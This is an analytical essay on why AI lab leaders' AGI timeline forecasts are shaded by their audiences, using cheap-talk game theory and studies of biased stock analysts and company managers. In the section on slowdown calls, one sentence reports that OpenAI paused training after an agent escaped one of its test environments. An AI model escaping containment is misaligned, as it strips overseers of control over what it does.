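A business choosing an AI supplier to use for several years wants one that will stay ahead, so labs have a reason to sound close to the next breakthrough. Brockman's remarks at the GPT-6 Astra launch made OpenAI sound close to one.

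Customers can pull a lab the other way on short-term forecasts, because some will wait if it announces that a much better model is due in the spring. A lab may therefore make bold forecasts about 2030 while staying vague about the next quarter. Customers may also hesitate to give important work to a system whose maker calls it dangerous, although Amodei says that responsible practices attract some customers as well as recruits. The evidence on customers is mostly indirect, and they probably influence what labs say less than investors do.

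### Rival labs

Rivals give a lab reasons to say nothing or to understate its progress. Competitors who learn that a method works can direct their computing power to it, and they have reason to hurry if they learn that the lab is far ahead. A lab might occasionally exaggerate its lead to discourage a smaller competitor, but the leading labs have more to lose by revealing what works.

When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, in November 2026, he acknowledged that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

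On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence and proposed perplexity as the shared measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented such limits as a way to keep people in charge. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, a later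 stage of training that the score does not cover.

The exchange had substance, because both companies gave rivals information they would normally have kept to themselves. They were also negotiating as competitors, since each would benefit from a limit that stopped the other first. Outsiders cannot tell which lab a limit would stop first until someone proposes a number. Neither curve gives a date for AGI, but since November outsiders have been able to compare claims that progress is speeding up with two labs' pretraining records.

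### Governments

Labs ask governments for help, and an early date makes the request urgent. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", an argument that matters more if AI is two years away than 20. Altman and Brockman likewise wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI "during this Administration", so officials would find it hard to leave the issue to their successors.

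The pull reverses when a government considers a rule the lab does not want. Lawmakers have less reason to act now if they believe dangerous AI is far off, so a lab that opposes a bill gains by calling the technology immature.

Safety thresholds have a similar effect on what labs report about the models they already have. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait after training a model that advances the frontier before they use it to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. A company could avoid it by deciding that its new model does not advance the frontier. OpenAI's plan would require a lab to show that it has enough safeguards before it crosses each capability threshold, which gives a lab near a threshold a reason to report a lower capability. A lab that did so could not easily tell the public that AGI was only months away.

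A reader therefore needs to know what the lab was asking for at the time. A lab has reason to give early dates when it wants chips, electricity or tighter export controls, and late dates when it opposes a rule. It also has reason to sound urgent when it supports a rule that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain.

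### The public, and blame for a missed date

A near date attracts more public attention than a distant one, and journalists may make it sound more dramatic. But a near date can also make the speaker sound foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" in politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction. Speakers who want to be taken seriously may give a later date than the one they believe, or leave the date out.

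They also have to live with the forecast afterward. Suppose a speaker expects to lose L units of reputation for each year that AGI comes after the stated date, and E units for each year that it comes before. Moving the stated date a little later helps if AGI has not arrived by then and hurts if it has. If p is the probability that AGI has arrived by the stated date, the speaker should keep moving the date until the two effects balance:

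L × (1 − p) = E × p, so p = L / (L + E)

Someone who suffers three times as much for being too early should therefore name the date by which AGI has a 75 percent chance of having arrived. For the forecaster in the earlier example, that is the end of 2040. Now suppose the forecaster is a founder raising money, who loses three units a year for naming too early a date but seven for naming too late a one, because investors will back a bolder competitor. The best date is then the one with a 30 percent chance, the end of 2028. The same beliefs have produced public dates 12 years apart. (The rule counts "never" as a very late date.)

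Speakers can also avoid blame by being vague. Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity gives no date, so he can't be blamed for missing one. Fear of blame may therefore lead speakers to omit dates more often than to push them back, and the dates that are still given will come disproportionately from confident people and those with something to gain.

### What the 2026 calls for a slowdown reveal about motive

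In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in AI development while preparing to sell shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about two weeks, each company published warnings that AI was moving too fast, released its most powerful model yet, offered free tools to developers and filed confidentially to go public.

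The timing proves little, though it looks suspicious, because a company trying to impress investors would publish around the release of a powerful model, and so would a company alarmed by what the model could do. What the companies gave up is more useful evidence. A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until others agree, and in September Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

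The labs have since taken some steps alone. Constantin reported that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an agent's escape from one of OpenAI's test environments, which gave the company a more immediate reason to stop than a belief about timelines. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic promised on November 30 to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore noted that Altman and Brockman's post on limits followed within hours. Rivalry may therefore have influenced when OpenAI spoke.

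People disagree about how much Anthropic is giving up. Huamani reported that on the day the company listed, Amodei told CNBC it could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also used a car but thought the new commitments amounted to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Amodei's comparison implies a cut of 55 percent and Häggström's a cut of about 6 percent, though neither figure is a measurement. If reaching superintelligence took six more generations of models, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. Each 14-day wait is also less than a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

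Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, then rose 8 percent on November 30 after news of the plan. One morning's trading cannot show why people bought, but the rise makes it hard to call the announcement a sacrifice by shareholders. Anthropic did lose time in a close race by delaying. That supports the view that its leaders take the risks seriously, but it does not show when they expect powerful AI.

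### The charge that short timelines are marketing

Some critics think both the dates and the warnings are sales talk. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) calls them "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan argues that by warning of catastrophe, the companies make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions in few hands. Meanwhile, politicians pay less attention to harms already happening, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, similarly told Barfield that the companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", so they call the technology too dangerous for anyone else to run, and everyone else comes to depend on them.

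The charge that short timelines are marketing is strongest if nobody is lying. Investors fund the founders who promise the most, those founders hire people who agree with them, and journalists quote whoever predicts the earliest date. The public then hears mainly from sincere people with short timelines. Their forecasts sell the companies as well as any advertisement could, and if a predicted date passes, a new one replaces it.

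Defenders of the labs reply that some founders held these views before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg predicted on his blog in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that AI would reach roughly human level in the 2020s. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. This is good evidence that the founders are sincere, but only Legg gave a timeline. It is also consistent with the version of the charge that says investors seek out sincere believers.

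Another reply is that frightening people invites regulation, and O'Sullivan's own example supports it. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. A company that wanted only light regulation would have been unwise to encourage such fears. Amodei is now asking for audits and for outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But a large lab can afford audits that a small competitor cannot. A rule that burdened its sponsor more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a rule, since it binds only Anthropic, but the wait is short.

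People with no lab to promote share many of these concerns. Barfield cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters outside the labs, and considers Amodei's plan too weak. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Independent experts probably would not find the plan too weak if it were just a sales pitch.

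Other experts without a stake disagree. Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025 or earlier, which is old for this field, and it covered whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive. Outside experts depend on the labs for much of their information, so their agreement with the labs is not entirely independent evidence.

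The charge that insiders' forecasts are marketing cannot easily explain why forecasts change. The labs wanted money and customers throughout 2026, yet Hassabis brought his AGI estimate forward by several years between January and October, so something else, such as faster progress or stiffer competition, must have contributed. Replies that appeal to sincere belief do not explain why the wording gets bolder in publicity. Anthropic's blog post, for example, was worded more boldly than its submission to the White House.

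The evidence is consistent with lab leaders mostly believing in short timelines and their companies publishing the boldest version of that view they can defend. So readers have more reason to doubt a forecast's certainty and precision than to doubt that the speaker expects major change soon.

The table shows how each audience pulls a leader who is speaking mainly to it. The strengths are rough judgments.

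| Audience | Direction | Strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and new investors | Sooner | Strong | Early AGI makes a stake more valuable |
| Lenders | Slightly sooner | Weak | Repayment is the same whether AGI is early or late |
| Recruits | Sooner | Moderate | Believers in short timelines are likelier to join |
| Current staff | Sooner, or later if alarm leads to resignations | Weak to moderate | Leaders need to motivate staff without frightening them away |
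| Customers | Sooner, but vague about the next model | Weak to moderate | Buyers want a supplier that will stay ahead |
| Rival labs | Later, or silence | Strong | Details help competitors to catch up |
| Governments, when the lab wants support | Sooner | Moderate to strong | Urgency helps the request |
| Governments, when a rule would bind the lab | Later | Moderate to strong | Distant risks and lower scores delay restrictions |
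| The public now | Sooner | Moderate | Near dates attract attention |
| The public after the date has passed | Later, or no date | Moderate | People remember a missed forecast |

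## When a statement from an interested speaker carries information

If readers know how a speaker's audience biases a forecast, they can adjust for it, but a fixed adjustment works only until the speaker expects it. Suppose founders who are raising money name dates about five years too early, and readers add five years. Once the founders expect this, they name dates ten years too early to get the effect they wanted, and readers have to add ten.

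Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can verify at the time. Most timelines are cheap talk or close to it. They can still be worth hearing, depending on how much the speaker's interests differ from the listener's and what the speaker loses by being wrong.

### A speaker who wants the estimate a little too high

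*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. In its simplest case, let the nearness of AGI be a number from 0 (very far off) to 1 (about to arrive). The speaker knows the number, while the listener at first considers every value equally likely. After hearing the speaker, the listener estimates the number. The listener wants the estimate to equal the truth, but the speaker wants it to be too high by an amount b, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the difference between the listener's estimate and the estimate they wanted.

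Suppose the truth is 0.5 and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high, so b is 0.1. If the listener believes the speaker, the speaker says 0.6. If the listener subtracts 0.1, the speaker says 0.7, and if the listener subtracts 0.2, the speaker says 0.8. As the listener subtracts more, the speaker eventually claims 1 whether the truth is 0.5 or 0.9, and the listener can no longer learn anything from the claim.

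A vaguer message can remain credible. Suppose the speaker says only "near" or "not near", and both sides know the dividing line is 0.3. If the listener hears "not near", they know the truth lies between 0 and 0.3 and estimate the midpoint, 0.15. If they hear "near", they estimate 0.65.

With the cutoff at 0.3, no speaker gains by using the wrong word. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants an estimate of 0.4. Both available estimates miss that by 0.25, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either word. If the truth is 0.2, the speaker wants 0.3. "Not near" misses that by 0.15 and "near" by 0.35, so the speaker says "not near". If the truth is 0.4, the speaker wants 0.5 and says "near", which gets closer.

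The same reasoning locates the line for other values of b. If the line is at c, the two estimates are c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A speaker who sees c wants c + b, which has to lie halfway between them:

c + b = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2, so c = 1/2 − 2b

As the bias b grows, the line moves down and "near" covers more of the scale. At b = 0.25 the line reaches 0, and "not near" covers nothing. Even a speaker who knows that the truth is 0 now wants the listener to estimate 0.25. A listener who believed this speaker would estimate 0, and one who ignored the speaker would estimate 0.5, so both would miss the speaker's target by 0.25. When the bias is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the speaker. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the professor compares such a speaker to a job applicant who tells the firm "I'm a good worker".

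A third word would not help when b is 0.1, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the next two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.05, three words would fit. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that talk divides the scale in this way, but supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

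A biased speaker can convey a lot of information with just two words. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) calculates that when the speaker's bias, b, is 0.1, the listener's average squared error is 37/1200, or about 0.031. With no information it would be about 0.083, so the speaker removes 63 percent of the error. The listener's mistrust also hurts the speaker, whose average loss is about 0.041. That loss would be 0.01 if the speaker could guarantee an exact and honest report.

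The main lesson for readers is to treat an interested speaker's exact date as a rough one. If a founder who needs money says 2029, readers may learn little more than if the founder had said "soon."

"Not near" is also the more informative answer, because it covers only 0.3 of the scale while "near" covers 0.7. It is a mild statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker's own position. An executive who tells investors that AGI is 15 years away has therefore given them more information than one who says it is close. When the same executive is fighting a bill, the bias is toward saying AGI is far off, so an admission that it is close is more informative.

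The model gives an upper limit on what a listener can learn. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Two people can get stuck this way even when their interests are close.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

Lab leaders usually have more than one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can either increase or reduce a speaker's credibility.

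Suppose a lab leader knows whether AGI is near or far and speaks to investors and regulators. The table uses invented numbers to show what the leader gains or loses when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| The truth | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| AGI is far | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Investors who think AGI is near provide more money. This raises the lab's payoff by 5 if they are right but only 2 if they are wrong, because they will later ask where the money went. Regulators who think AGI is near impose strict rules. This lowers the lab's payoff by 3 if AGI is near and by 4 if it is far, because the lab then has to operate under the rules for longer.

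In private meetings, this leader always tells investors "near" and regulators "far", whatever the truth is, so neither audience learns anything. In public, both audiences hear the same statement. The leader's payoff is then 2 higher for telling the truth than for lying, whether the truth is "near" or "far", so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest it might apply to a company that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

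Opposite incentives alone don't make a public statement informative. If the leader gained 5 from investors' belief and lost 3 from strict rules whatever the truth, the leader would say "near" in public every time. Which incentive is stronger has to depend on the facts. Regulators' presence in the audience is therefore a reason to trust a public forecast only if the speaker would have gained by saying something else had the facts been different.

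A second audience can also prevent honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A lab might tell a government agency candidly how fast its research is moving if the two want the same thing, but say nothing useful if rival labs are listening. Confidential testimony to officials can therefore be better evidence than an interview, although outsiders rarely get to read it.

Speakers may also prefer to stay vague. Suppose that, without a clear statement, investors keep funding the lab as if AGI were near while regulators hold off as if it were far. The leader in the table then gets 5 if AGI is near and 4 if it is far, compared with 2 for telling everyone the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two candidates for one promotion by not revealing who will get it. Brockman's remark about an "AGI era" would serve this purpose well, though he may not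 have intended it, since it could encourage investors without giving officials a date.

Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such situations in a laboratory. Participants conveyed more information when the theory allowed honest communication than when it predicted only empty talk, and adding a second audience clearly changed what a speaker communicated to the first audience.

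Listeners can also consult several speakers with opposing interests. Lu (2017) found that consulting several speakers does not reveal the whole truth, but that it helps to choose ones whose biases are small and opposite. A lab's chief executive and LeCun, whose start-up is building an alternative to language models, have opposite biases, though probably not small ones.

### Standing out or looking well informed

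Some speakers care more about what listeners think of them than about what listeners do. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied two groups of such forecasters and found that the groups err in opposite directions.

Suppose public information points to AGI in 2040 and a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, an honest forecaster would say 2035.

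Suppose many forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to whoever comes closest. Moving slightly earlier than 2035 hardly reduces the forecaster's chance of being right, but it means sharing the prize with fewer people, because most rivals are near 2040. Everyone therefore gives private evidence too much weight, in this example 62 percent instead of 50, and the forecaster says about 2034. A rival whose evidence pointed to 2050 would say 2046 instead of 2045. The contest exaggerates differences between forecasts without favoring early dates as such.

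Other forecasters want a reputation for having good information. Their audience judges each forecaster's evidence once AGI arrives. Suppose people already expect AGI in 2040, and a forecaster has evidence pointing to 2030. Giving the two equal weight, the forecaster expects AGI in 2035. If the forecaster says 2035, an audience that assumes honesty will infer that the evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 2035, when they expect AGI to arrive. An honest person with that evidence would say mid-2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040. The forecaster therefore says mid-2037 instead of 2035, which halves the forecast's distance from what people already believe.

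A clever audience will notice this, but it cannot work backward to the honest forecast. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, precise messages stop being credible. In the simplest stable outcome, forecasters say only whether they expect AGI before or after 2040. Such forecasts are right on average but omit much of what the forecasters know.

Founders of smaller labs and researchers building a public following seem to be in a contest for attention, in which repeating a common forecast gets them little notice. Musk's "this year or next" looks like a forecast made to stand out, and LeCun's flat dismissal of language models could be the same thing from a skeptic. But both would say the same things if they sincerely believed them.

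Concern for reputation better explains what is said by researchers with long careers ahead of them and by staff who advise governments. Its effect on their forecasts depends on whose beliefs they treat as the consensus. An academic who plays safe may drift toward the survey estimate of 2047, while a lab employee who plays safe among colleagues may drift toward a date only a few years away. A reader who assumed that caution always meant later dates would misread the employee.

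Insiders may also know how good their information is, which changes the result. Well-informed people differ more from the consensus on average, so someone who wants to look well informed has a reason to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen concluded that forecasters concerned about accuracy are conservative if they do not know their own ability but exaggerate if they know it well enough. A chief scientist who has just seen an unreleased model may be more tempted to exaggerate than a junior engineer.

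Both distortions require a consensus to copy or avoid. With no public information, honest forecasting would be stable in both of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models. In an experiment in Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*, people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. AGI timelines are very uncertain, so reputation may distort forecasts of them less than forecasts of next year's economic growth.

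### What a penalty for error does

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters report honestly if the audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. Lab leaders would still have other reasons to shade their forecasts, and a short calculation shows how those reasons balance against the reward for accuracy.

Suppose a speaker believes that AGI has probability p of arriving by some date and publicly states a probability r. Investors or admirers reward the speaker with k for each unit of stated probability, so the reward is kr. When the date comes, the speaker pays a penalty of s times the squared error. That is s(1 − r)² if AGI has arrived and sr² if it has not. The expected penalty is:

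s[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = s(r − p)² + sp(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the speaker says. The speaker therefore chooses r to make kr − s(r − p)² as large as possible. Raising r slightly adds k to the reward and 2s(r − p) to the penalty, and the best report is the one at which these are equal:

k = 2s(r − p), so r = p + k/(2s)

With p = 0.2, s = 1 and k = 0.4, the best report is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, twice the probability the speaker believes. If the penalty were ten times as heavy (s = 10), the best report would fall to 0.22. A speaker who gains from sounding cautious has a negative k and understates the probability.

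In this case, a listener who knows k and s can subtract 0.2 from the stated 0.4 to recover the speaker's true belief. The speaker has no reason to respond by exaggerating more, because each further step brings the same reward and a growing penalty. Subtraction fails only at the ends of the scale. With these numbers, everyone who believes 0.8 or more will say 1, so the listener cannot tell them apart.

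In practice, listeners have to guess k. A listener who hears 0.4 and thinks k could be anything from 0 to 0.8 can conclude only that the speaker's real estimate is between 0 and 0.4. With a penalty of 10, the same listener can narrow it to between 0.36 and 0.4. A heavy penalty therefore helps even listeners who know little about the speaker's motives.

### Bets, anonymous answers and prediction markets

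A public bet can create a penalty, but it has to be large compared with what the speaker gains from the forecast. Suppose an engineer would gain $100 in all by moving a stated probability from 0 to 1. A $1,000 penalty is enough to limit the shading to five percentage points. If a founder's shares gain $1 million for every percentage point, the same limit would take a $1 billion penalty. A founder's $10,000 bet is mostly publicity, although losing it might be embarrassing enough to matter.

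Most bets also reveal less than a scored probability does. Someone who gives AGI only a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030 might still accept an even-money bet of $10,000 that it will, if the attention is worth more to them than the $4,000 they expect to lose. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't prove that they think AGI by 2030 is more likely than not. The bet is a costly signal, meaning one too expensive for a person who does not hold the belief, only if the expected loss outweighs the value of the attention.

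Employees' shares may be worth a fortune if AGI comes early and much less if it does not. A bet on a late date would pay out when the shares are worth less, so an employee could sensibly make that bet without expecting AGI to be late.

Anonymity removes the reward for slanting a forecast, since nobody can credit the speaker with it. It usually removes the penalty for being wrong too, so respondents can be honest but have little reason to think hard. They may also still have some reason to slant their answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1997 analysis of an anonymous survey of economic forecasters, which found that respondents faced much the same incentives as forecasters who gave their names. Many professionals send a survey the same numbers they sell to clients, and lab staff may likewise repeat the date they give at work. A better survey would keep names from the public but track each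 respondent privately and pay for accuracy.

Traders in prediction markets can earn money for being accurate without making a statement. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20 percent. An insider who knows the chance is 40 percent expects to make 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest markets, have courted people with inside information for this reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

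Early in 2026, OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report in which a spokesperson said the company forbids employees to use such information for personal gain. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

Others may have done the same. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one case, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing suggests inside knowledge but does not identify the traders.

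Market operators also look for such trades. Kalshi found that an employee of YouTube star MrBeast's company had traded about $4,000 on markets about his videos with "near-perfect" success, and the company fired the employee (Fortune, 2026).

An employee who risks a well-paid job to profit from a prediction market will want to be almost certain of winning soon. Employees are therefore more likely to bet on next week's product launch than on AGI by 2030, because none of them can be sure about AGI and the bet would tie up their money for years. A sudden price change before a launch may therefore be good evidence of what insiders know, while a long-range AGI price probably reflects mostly what outsiders think.

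Under its rules, OpenAI could fire an employee for betting on a forecast based on what its unreleased models can do. Such rules protect legitimate secrets, but they also deprive outsiders of some of the best evidence.

### Where the models do not fit AI labs

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth, but nobody at an AI lab knows when AGI will arrive. Even a perfect correction for bias would recover only what the speaker believes, which could still be wrong.

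Their listener also knows the speaker's bias exactly, while outsiders have to guess at it, but statements can still be informative when the bias is uncertain. Blume and colleagues describe later work in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is biased. Unbiased speakers can then convey low values precisely, because a speaker who wants a high estimate would not imitate them. This is another reason to take notice when someone at a lab says progress is slower than expected, unless a rule or rival gives them a reason to say so.

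Listeners are not always as skeptical as the theory requires. If some investors believe whatever they hear, speakers gain by exaggerating and everyone hears inflated claims, though careful readers can sometimes still discount them. Lab executives can also face lawsuits or ridicule for what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* presents one of the economic models that cover such situations. Insiders usually have several motives at once, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in a single model.

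Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they forecast, but labs can. Predicting an early date may attract money that brings AGI closer, and a warning may lead to rules that delay it. Labs can also slow the work themselves, as Anthropic did when it delayed training.

Penalties for error also require an event that everyone can recognize. If a speaker never defines AGI, nobody can show that the forecast failed, so s is close to zero and even a small reward makes claiming near certainty worthwhile. Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 carries a larger penalty for error, partly because Greenblatt has made it testable.

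## How far interested forecasters have erred in other industries

To correct for a speaker's bias, a reader has to estimate how large it is. AGI forecasts offer little help because so few of their predicted dates have passed. But people in other industries have long made forecasts with money at stake, and researchers have compared many of them with what happened.

### Analysts whose employers had shares to sell

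When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The bank usually also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and it often pays them more if they help win underwriting business. These analysts help examine the company before the sale, so they should know it better than other analysts do. Like staff at an AI lab, they have better information than outsiders and a stake.

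*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) tested whether underwriters' inside knowledge outweighs their conflict of interest. If it does, their analysts' picks should do better than other brokers'. Among 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, the study found 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from other brokers. Over the next year, the underwriters' picks did 5.3 percentage points worse than shares in companies of similar size, while the other brokers' picks did 13.1 points better.

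Allowing for company size, industry and timing reduced the 18.4-point gap only to 15.5 points. Lack of skill alone does not explain the gap either, because 12 of the 14 largest banks did better when they recommended companies that another bank had brought to market. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, as if to prop them up, whereas other analysts tended to recommend ones that had just risen.

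Investors seem to have discounted underwriters' recommendations only slightly. Stock prices rose 2.7 percent in the three days around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4 percent around another broker's. The 1.7-point difference could be due to chance, and it was less than a tenth of the gap between the two groups a year later.

The analysts may have sincerely overvalued the companies. A company is likely to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the bank that wins the business may be the one that has overestimated the company most. People also tend to think their own projects are special. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether honest overvaluation or a deliberate favor to the client better explained the findings. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the deliberate favor, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, for whom this was an unflattering answer. But the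 survey was small and recorded only opinions about motives, and press stories may have influenced those opinions.

Employers can also bias forecasts by promoting optimists, even if no analyst deliberately skews a forecast. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious firms as a step up. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose earnings forecasts were most often above the average of their competitors' were 90 percent more likely than others to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down from a top firm. Moves up were rare, so the 90 percent amounts to only about 2.5 percentage points a year, though this advantage adds up over a career.

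Accuracy also helped analysts, and the most accurate were 52 percent more likely to move up. But it did less to protect analysts from moving down when they covered companies their employer had underwritten, and it counted for less during the late-1990s stock market boom. Hong and Kubik mention press accounts of Jonathan Cohen's departure from Merrill Lynch. In those accounts, Cohen relied on valuation models and would not go along with companies' own projections, while his replacement, Henry Blodget, was happy to use them. Blodget may have believed every number he published. If AI labs promote people the same way during the present boom, their senior staff will have shorter timelines than their junior staff, even if everyone is sincere.

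### Comparing what one speaker tells different audiences

*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009, published in a journal in 2014) separates strategy from sincere optimism by using two kinds of advice that analysts give about the same company. They recommend whether to buy, hold or sell its stock, and they forecast its earnings per share.

Small investors tend to take analysts' recommendations at face value, while large investors allow for their usual upward bias. The company's managers like a favorable recommendation, but just before they announce results, they prefer a low earnings forecast that they can beat. If an analyst sincerely thinks too highly of the company, both the recommendation and the forecast should therefore be too positive, but if the analyst is trying to please, the recommendation should be glowing and the forecast low.

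Among analysts whose banks had underwritten the company, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. Analysts without such ties did not show this mismatch as a group, though many individuals did. The mismatch tended to persist, so an analyst's record helped to show how far to trust the next recommendation. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who issued such mismatched recommendations and forecasts lost some accuracy but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

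A mismatch of this kind is strong evidence that an analyst is shading advice strategically, but a match is only weak evidence against it. The analyst might shade both kinds of advice upward, or might believe in the company so strongly that any shading is hard to detect.

A reader can apply the same test to an AI executive. Vera, the invented executive who told investors 2030 and a regulator 2045, would fail it. If she had told both audiences 2030, she might be sincere, or she might want something from the regulator that an early date would help her get. The test therefore requires that the speaker have incentives to give the two audiences different dates. The statements must also concern the same event and come from about the same time, since a forecaster can honestly change a date when new evidence arrives.

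Anthropic's prediction from March 2025 comes close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic worded its blog post more boldly than the White House submission that the post announced. Careless summarizing can explain the difference, though new evidence can't, so this one mismatch shows little about motive. A long series of forecasts that were bolder for investors than for lawmakers considering a rule Anthropic opposed would be much harder to blame on carelessness.

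Forecasters' private remarks would be the best comparison for their public forecasts, but outsiders seldom hear them. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, cite earlier research suggesting that analysts publish overly optimistic advice for ordinary investors while giving useful information to a small group of fund managers.

### Company managers and the chance of being caught

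When managers forecast their own company's profits, the company publishes audited results within a year, a check that AI forecasters mostly escape. Rogers and Stocken (2002) studied what happens when that check is weak in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They compared 955 forecasts made by 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000 with the earnings the companies later reported. The average forecast came about six months before the end of the financial year.

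Some companies' earnings are hard for anyone to predict, so a manager who misses by a wide margin can plausibly blame bad luck. Rogers and Stocken measured this difficulty partly by how much outside analysts disagreed and how far off those analysts' past forecasts had been. When earnings were hard to predict, managers of companies in financial trouble gave more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy ones, presumably to keep investors' support. Managers in industries with a few dominant companies gave more pessimistic forecasts, presumably to make the market look less attractive to new competitors. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that managers manipulate forecasts less when they are more likely to be exposed.

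AI labs can resemble both groups, because they need enormous amounts of money and only a few of them compete at the frontier. Their forecasts are also much harder to check than forecasts of next year's profits. The findings suggest that labs will skew their forecasts considerably, in a direction that depends on whether they are more concerned with investors or rivals.

Investors corrected almost immediately for the likely bias in managers' good news. At first they took bad news at face value, although it was predictably biased too. Pessimistic forecasts can therefore be self-serving, and when someone at a lab says that progress is slow, readers should check whether the speaker gains from saying so before treating it as a statement against interest.

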